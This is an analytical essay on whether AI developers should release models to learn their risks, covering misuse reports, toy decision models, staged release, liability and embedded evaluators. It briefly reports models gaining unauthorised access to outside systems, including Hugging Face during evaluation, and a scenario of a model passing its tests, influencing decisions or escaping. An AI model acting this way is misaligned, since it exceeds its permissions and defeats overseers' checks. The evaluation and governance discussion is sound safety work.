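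Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic credits safeguards with greatly reducing these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The lack of reported misuse is reassuring, but the public had access to Fable for only about two months of the period covered. Attackers may also have preferred older models that refused them less often, or may have used Fable without Anthropic noticing. Readers can't tell from the report which explanation is right, and only Anthropic's would show that the safeguards had stopped determined attackers.

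A single developer sees only part of a malicious operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI again found attackers using different models for different parts of their work in its 2026 report of the same name. The company can therefore learn something about how people misuse its rivals' models, but it may never see the finished videos or know how many people they fooled.

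Developers could estimate how many attackers they miss by comparing lists of those they catch. Suppose one company catches 200 attackers, another catches 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The second company has caught a tenth of the first company's attackers. If it has also caught a tenth of all attackers who use both companies' models, there are about 1,000 of them, most of whom neither company has caught. The true number would probably be higher, because both companies are likely to catch the same careless attackers. The method would also miss anyone who used only one company's models.

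Some reports do estimate the effect of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake expert organisation with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. OpenAI judged that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences. This judgement is closer to a measure of realised risk than a count of banned accounts, but it covers only one campaign and doesn't give a rate of harm across all users.

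Official sources don't yet fill these gaps. The OECD's incident monitor relies on press coverage, so it is unlikely to include misuse that never reached the news. Under SB 53, developers must report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, but they can't report attacks they haven't detected.

### What only wide use reveals

Four of the quantities that determine a model's realised risk depend on large numbers of ordinary people, attackers and defenders. A developer can learn something about these quantities without releasing its own model, but only some of the evidence comes from people like those who would use it.

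| Unknown | Vetted partners | Staff | A rival's public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people attempt harm | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A minimum, from the accounts the rival catches |
| How attackers adapt | Very little | Very little | A good deal, if the rival shares what it sees |
| How fast defenders respond | The partners' own speed | Only the company's speed | The wider response to attacks of similar strength |
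| How often safeguards block harmless work | Mostly security work | Mostly the company's own work | The rival's safeguards, not the developer's |

The number of people who attempt harm partly depends on the release itself. A stronger or cheaper model may attract criminals who ignored the last one, while strict safeguards may send them elsewhere. Counting attackers on a weaker model is therefore only a rough guide to how many a new model would attract. Even after release, the developer can count only the attempts it detects and has to estimate the rest.

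Attackers also learn from failure. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, AI agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. Testers can try something similar before release, but they have limited time and can't foresee every method attackers will invent.

If even a few attackers learn to bypass a safeguard, it can lose much of its benefit. In an earlier example, 1,000 people tried to misuse a model and safeguards stopped 99% of them, so ten got through. If just 5% of the 1,000 learned a bypass that always worked, about 60 would get through. How attackers share information affects whether such a bypass spreads and how quickly the developer can close it. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a method of running largely autonomous attacks in one suspected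 state campaign. It reports that by September 2026 the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

The damage an attack does depends on how quickly defenders stop it. In one case in the same report, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a security team that responded the next morning would have been too late to prevent the takeover. Partners that maintain important software can show how quickly they repair a flaw, but the repair protects a hospital or hotel only after it is installed there. Real attacks against many organisations reveal how long that takes.

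A developer can partly measure how often its safeguards block harmless work by running a new classifier on old conversations, including those from its earlier public models. Wide use of the new model adds requests that few people would have made of a weaker one, and complaints from people whose work the classifier has blocked. Even then, the developer will tend to underestimate how much useful work it has prevented, because a biologist who gives up after several refusals won't appear in the logs again.

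## When is finding out worth the danger, and who should bear it?

Whether exploration is justified depends on how much damage a bad trial would do and who would suffer it. A bank that makes trial loans to a group it distrusts can lose only the money it lends, but a developer that releases a model partly to learn about it puts other people at risk and may be unable to undo the worst of the harm.

### How much damage a trial can justify

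In the earlier example, a learner could take a safe 0.5 in every period or try a new option that had a 40% chance of always yielding 1. A failed trial yielded nothing. Suppose a failed trial also does damage of K, once, and the learner gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. A good result then brings an extra 0.5 in every period, worth 5 in total (0.5 / (1 − 0.9)). A bad result costs the 0.5 the learner gave up, plus K. The trial is worthwhile when

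0.4 × 5 > 0.6 × (0.5 + K)

which means when K is below about 2.8, or less than six periods of safe income. A more patient learner can accept more damage. If it weights the next period at 0.99, the limit rises to about 33.

Patience doesn't make the trial worthwhile if failure also ends the safe income. Suppose a failed trial leaves the learner with nothing in that period and every later one. The learner is then choosing between a 40% chance of 1 in every period and a certain 0.5 in every period, so the safe option is better however much it cares about the future. A failed trial would show that the new option was bad, but the learner could no longer use that information.

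A trial can also be worthwhile but worse than waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a dangerous technology that society can't reverse. People learn about it by developing it further, which is risky, and by letting time pass, which has a downside because they are impatient. In the example, if K is 2, a trial now is worth 0.5 more than never trying. But if evidence the learner could get without its own trial were going to settle the question anyway, the learner would do better to wait for it for up to 13 periods, or up to five if K is 1. Somebody has to produce that evidence, though, and none will arrive if every developer is waiting for another to go first.

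### When other people pay, and when they benefit

The damage from a release may fall mostly on people other than the developer. Korzekwa wrote in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) that the costs of a catastrophe from advanced AI would be "almost entirely external". Suppose K is 20 and the developer bears only a tenth of it. The developer expects to gain 0.5 from the trial (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2.5), so it goes ahead. Counting everyone's losses, the trial has an expected net loss of 10.3.

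The opposite problem arises when rivals can use the results. Suppose the developer pays for all the damage, and four other developers can switch to the new option one period later if it works. Each of the four expects to gain 1.8, but the developer making the decision has no reason to count their gains.

| Who decides | Trial goes ahead if K is below |
|---|---|
| Developer that pays for all the damage and counts only its own gains | 2.8 |
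| Developer that pays for a tenth of the damage and counts only its own gains | 28 |
| Somebody who counts all the damage and all five developers' gains | 14.8 |

Companies will probably release models too readily, because a release brings in revenue while much of the possible damage falls on others. The same companies will probably run too few large laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices make weapons, because the company that runs a study pays for it and its rivals learn nearly as much from the results. If that's right, the better policy is to pay for studies and not to reward releases.

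*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds, in an economic model, that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the risk, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt the technology at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally doesn't fully correct the pace.

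### The argument for releasing early

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that safety-minded people underestimate the downsides of withholding models. The Project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

The essay is mostly about two dangers, an AI that seizes power for its own goals and one that seizes it for a small group of people. It describes a company that repeatedly uses a new model internally to build a stronger one, releases the stronger one if it seems safe, then uses that model to build the next. Even if a takeover happened only after a public release, the goals of the model responsible would have come from the internal model that built it. A check at release could come too late, because by then the dangerous model might be able to pass its tests, influence the decision or escape.

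Delaying a release widens the gap between the models a company uses and those the public can see. The essay argues that this gives society less time to understand and react to new capabilities, concentrates those capabilities in a few hands, and deprives outside researchers of better models to study and use. Restricted access would recover some of the benefits of a full release, but the essay's guess is that it would miss most of them. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it.

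Fable 5's first weeks offer some evidence that releasing a model helps outsiders learn about it. Within days of the release, outsiders had objected to hidden limits on the model, and Amazon's researchers had found a way past its safeguards. But they learned about the safeguards and the company's choices, not about whether the model had hidden goals. Public use would reduce the risk of a takeover mainly by changing what researchers, voters and governments do next, and nobody has measured that effect.

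### Misuse, rival research and harm that lasts

Early release also gives criminals a better tool. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It considers the effect of delay unclear over the following one to five years, because release also helps more defenders and shows people which dangers are real. It expects delay to be harmful in the long term, when the greatest threats may come from technologies not yet invented.

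The balance differs between kinds of misuse. The essay suggests that attackers have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that refusing dangerous requests harms defenders less in biology. That favours releasing a model with strict biological safeguards over withholding it, provided the safeguards hold.

The essay also considers always keeping public models well behind internal ones, which would give defenders a lasting head start. It objects that this would be expensive and take discipline. If a company later abandoned the policy, the public would face a sudden jump in capability instead of a series of small steps.

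Its judgement about Mythos rests on the risk of a global catastrophe, which it considers low. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the risk of cyberattacks. Attacks on hospitals or water companies can do serious harm without threatening civilisation, and preventing that harm might be reason enough for a delay that gave defenders time to repair their software.

The essay argues that the largest drawback of early release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals' research. Other companies can use a public model to automate their own research or train their models on its answers. This brings dangerous capabilities closer and shrinks the leading company's head start, which it might otherwise use for safety work. The essay guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this harm, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If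 such blocks work, they weaken the objection, but they also prevent outside safety researchers from using the models in some of the ways that make early release attractive.

Training a model can be harder to reverse than releasing it. METR points out that a company can end the risk from a hosted model's users by taking the model offline. But once the company has trained the model, the risk of theft remains even if nobody is using it.

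Switching off a model doesn't reverse what people have already done with it. Criminals keep the data they stole, a rival keeps any model it trained on its answers, and a released pathogen keeps spreading. A developer can limit how long a trial lasts by withdrawing the model, but not how much harm one successful user does before then.

### Why safety duties shouldn't depend only on release

Laws that require safety checks before release can backfire, because a company that finds the checks burdensome can avoid or postpone them by keeping the model internal. If it does want to release the model, the checks delay its revenue, so its staff will be under pressure to finish them quickly.

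METR explains the appeal of this kind of rule by comparing it to crash tests, which suit cars because the main danger is to the people who use them. METR would treat powerful AI more like research on dangerous pathogens, which society subjects to strict security long before anyone uses it.

*Beware delaying public deployment* lists rules that could delay release. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report with assessments of catastrophic risk before releasing a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. SB 53 also requires the confidential summaries of internal risk described earlier, so some of its requirements apply even without a release.

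Regular reports on all of a company's models would avoid giving the company an incentive to withhold models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies during a fixed four-week window.

If reports follow a fixed schedule, a company might train a dangerous model the day after one report and use it until the next. Evidence about the previous model covers that interval only if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin. Regular reports therefore can't replace checks before risky steps, including training and internal use. METR still considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient.

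### Slowing development too

*Beware delaying public deployment* advises AI companies not to delay releasing a model publicly unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that could nearly or fully automate AI research, it prefers that companies release them before using them for that research. If a model would be too dangerous to use anywhere, the company may need to refrain from training it.

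Releasing a model before using it for internal research would expose the public, rather than staff, to faults like those of the early Mythos Preview. The essay concedes that internal use helps a company assess a model, but favors a first trial in a less consequential setting than AI research. A company could, for example, let staff use the model for customer support or accounting before giving it access to research code.

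The faster a company improves its models, the further its internal models pull ahead of its released ones during a delay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and a companion review drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. At twice the old speed, withholding a model for four months opens as wide a gap as eight months would have before. If the company halved its speed, it could test for twice as long without widening the gap.

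Slower development would also keep evidence relevant for longer. For example, the laboratory trial of novices would have been more informative about current models if models had advanced less before its results appeared.

A company can't get all these benefits by slowing down alone, because its rivals might catch up and their releases would then determine what the public faced. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some training to improve safety, but expects that lasting progress will probably need shared standards across the industry and between countries. Anthropic has also moved towards this view. White (2026) reports in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement,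 meaning AI that helps to build its own successors.

Speed limits delay evidence that comes only from building stronger models. *Technology Speed Limits* judges an earlier call for restraint premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. It still defends speed limits in principle as a way to protect the public from companies that take too much risk. The paper appeared in June 2026, before Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so the paper's reassuring view of the record needs some revision.

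### What could take the place of the subsidy

Paying an AI developer to make a dangerous release would not work the way the temporary subsidy does for Bank L. Suppose K is 20 and the developer bears all of it. An expected payment of 10.3 would persuade the developer to run the trial, but it would only shift the trial's expected net loss of 10.3 to whoever funded the payment.

Compensation can make up for lost money but not for deaths in an epidemic, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no institution able to pay the survivors. The people at risk also haven't agreed to trade their safety for money. A useful substitute for the subsidy therefore has to reduce the chance or size of the harm, or produce the evidence another way.

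Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage release policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must try it in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited exposure. It then uses the sandbox results to decide whether to allow public release or withdraw the algorithm. In their model, this policy produces the best outcome for society.

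Releasing a model in stages can reduce the number of incidents it causes before the developer learns that it is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model would cause 20 serious incidents a month if everyone could use it, and that the developer needs a month to trace them. Immediate release would cause about 20 incidents before the developer could react. If the developer instead gives the model to 1% of users for a month, then 10% for a month, and stops if it finds any incident, it has an 89% chance of stopping before full release. The expected number of incidents by the end of the first month of full release falls from 20 to about four.

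This works because the incidents are frequent. If the danger were a single catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening in each year of full release, a one-month release to 10% of users would have only about a 1-in-12,000 chance of revealing it. The developer would need a rule for stopping the release in response to warning signs, such as a serious attempt that got past the first layer of safeguards.

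Releasing a model in small stages also limits losses less reliably than making small loans does. A lender can lose only a sixth as much on a loan a sixth of the normal size. Giving a model to a tenth of its potential users makes it less likely that someone who would use it to cause a catastrophe has access, but if one such person does, the catastrophe could be just as large.

A developer should write down its stopping rule before it sees any revenue from the trial, because revenue would give it a reason to explain away bad results. It also needs a rule for widening access. Without one, it could keep a model restricted indefinitely, and outsiders couldn't tell which result would have led to a wider release.

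Outside funding works well when the obstacle is the cost of a test rather than the danger of a release. A public body or charity could fund a laboratory trial with enough novices to settle whether a current model helps them. It could also choose the researchers and require results before the model becomes obsolete.

Independent evaluation has been cheap compared with the industry it examines. METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture now each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, about 80 times what METR sought for one line of work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for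 funding independent evaluation. A developer that selects and pays its own evaluators can shape the questions they ask, which is a reason to route at least some of the money through somebody else.

**Liability and insurance.** A developer that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to avoid bad trials, but it can't pay more than it owns. If a catastrophe would do ten times as much damage as the company is worth, the company would bear at most a tenth of the loss, like the developer in the table that accepts a K of up to 28.

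A developer's optimism causes another problem. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes set to match the harm fail because developers and regulators disagree about the risk and regulators can't see what developers believe. Liability is open to a similar objection. Suppose a model would do 1,000 in damage if it is dangerous and released, and the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. A developer that thinks the chance is 1% expects to pay 10, so it would release a model worth 50 even though the regulator expects harm of 100. A penalty ten times as large would stop it, but would also stop a second developer that agreed with the regulator and had a model worth 300, which the regulator would have wanted released.

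An insurer would add a second opinion, and it could pay for tests or demand safeguards before offering cover. But there is no claims history for a kind of model that no one has released, so the insurer would have to price the first policy using much the same tests as the developer. A high premium could reflect real danger or only the lack of evidence.

*Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that liability would discourage public release without affecting internal use, which the paper expects to cause no direct harm. But OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. Liability for such incidents would give companies a reason to make internal work safer too, and would reduce the advantage of keeping a model in-house.

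### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can gather evidence without exposing the public to a new model. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access comparable to an employee's and has no veto over their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does and to share conclusions that rest on information too sensitive to publish.

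METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. This work produced the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which outsiders could hardly have established from public models alone.

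OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements for four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems that control them. The team will study whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs in internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

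The other three organisations will do different work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating on the task that earns a model its reward). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that METR will search the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for faults that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

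These studies could help resolve a deadlock over misalignment, because Transluce's work may show which of OpenAI's own results deserve more weight. Access during training also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

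Some evidence about misuse comes only from the public, so evaluators can't supply it, even specialists in biological risks such as Anthropic's partner SecureBio. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

The terms also limit what everyone else can learn. METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the supporting evidence, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate rivals. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing material. White, the head of its UK office, accepted in a letter of 4 December that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

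Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, partly because companies learn about one another's safety work mainly through public documents. Social and legal barriers make it hard for rivals to exchange details privately. The redactions may well prevent a dangerous acceleration, but they also keep useful safety findings from other developers, who may have to run the same risky experiments themselves.

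According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how that affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

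In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues more broadly that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company can't revoke. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Evaluators need authority most when a company wants to release a model they consider dangerous. They need it less when the company overestimates the risk, because a company that could earn money from a release has a reason to listen to good news. They need independence in both cases, because a reassuring report from a friendly evaluator should hardly change anyone's estimate, even if it is correct.

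### When a permanent refusal is right

A developer can be right never to release a kind of model, even though it then never tests its belief about how the public would use such a model. Suppose K is 1,000 in the earlier example, with the next period still weighted at 0.9. The learner should run the trial only if it is more than about 99.5% sure that the option is good. If it is 99% sure, the expected gain is about 5 and the expected loss is about 10, so it should refuse, and keep refusing for as long as its evidence stays the same.

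If the learner's probabilities are well calibrated, 99 of every 100 such refusals will reject a good option. Each of those 99 is a learning trap, but refusing is still the best policy because the learner can't tell which of the 100 options would cause the disaster.

The argument against releasing a model to learn its risk is strongest when the release would teach the developer little, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help somebody start an epidemic. The developer would accept a danger it could not undo in exchange for very weak evidence.

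This reasoning can also support a bad decision, because any refusal looks justified if the developer assumes a large enough K. The estimate of possible damage may itself be an untested belief. A developer that refuses on these grounds should therefore explain how the disaster would happen, why its safeguards would not prevent it and what evidence would change its mind, so that others can check the argument.

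A developer that refuses a trial release may still have good reason to keep investigating. In the example with a K of 1,000, a harmless study that showed for certain whether the option was good would be worth almost 5 to the learner, or about ten periods of safe income. The learner should be willing to spend nearly that much on the study while still refusing the trial.
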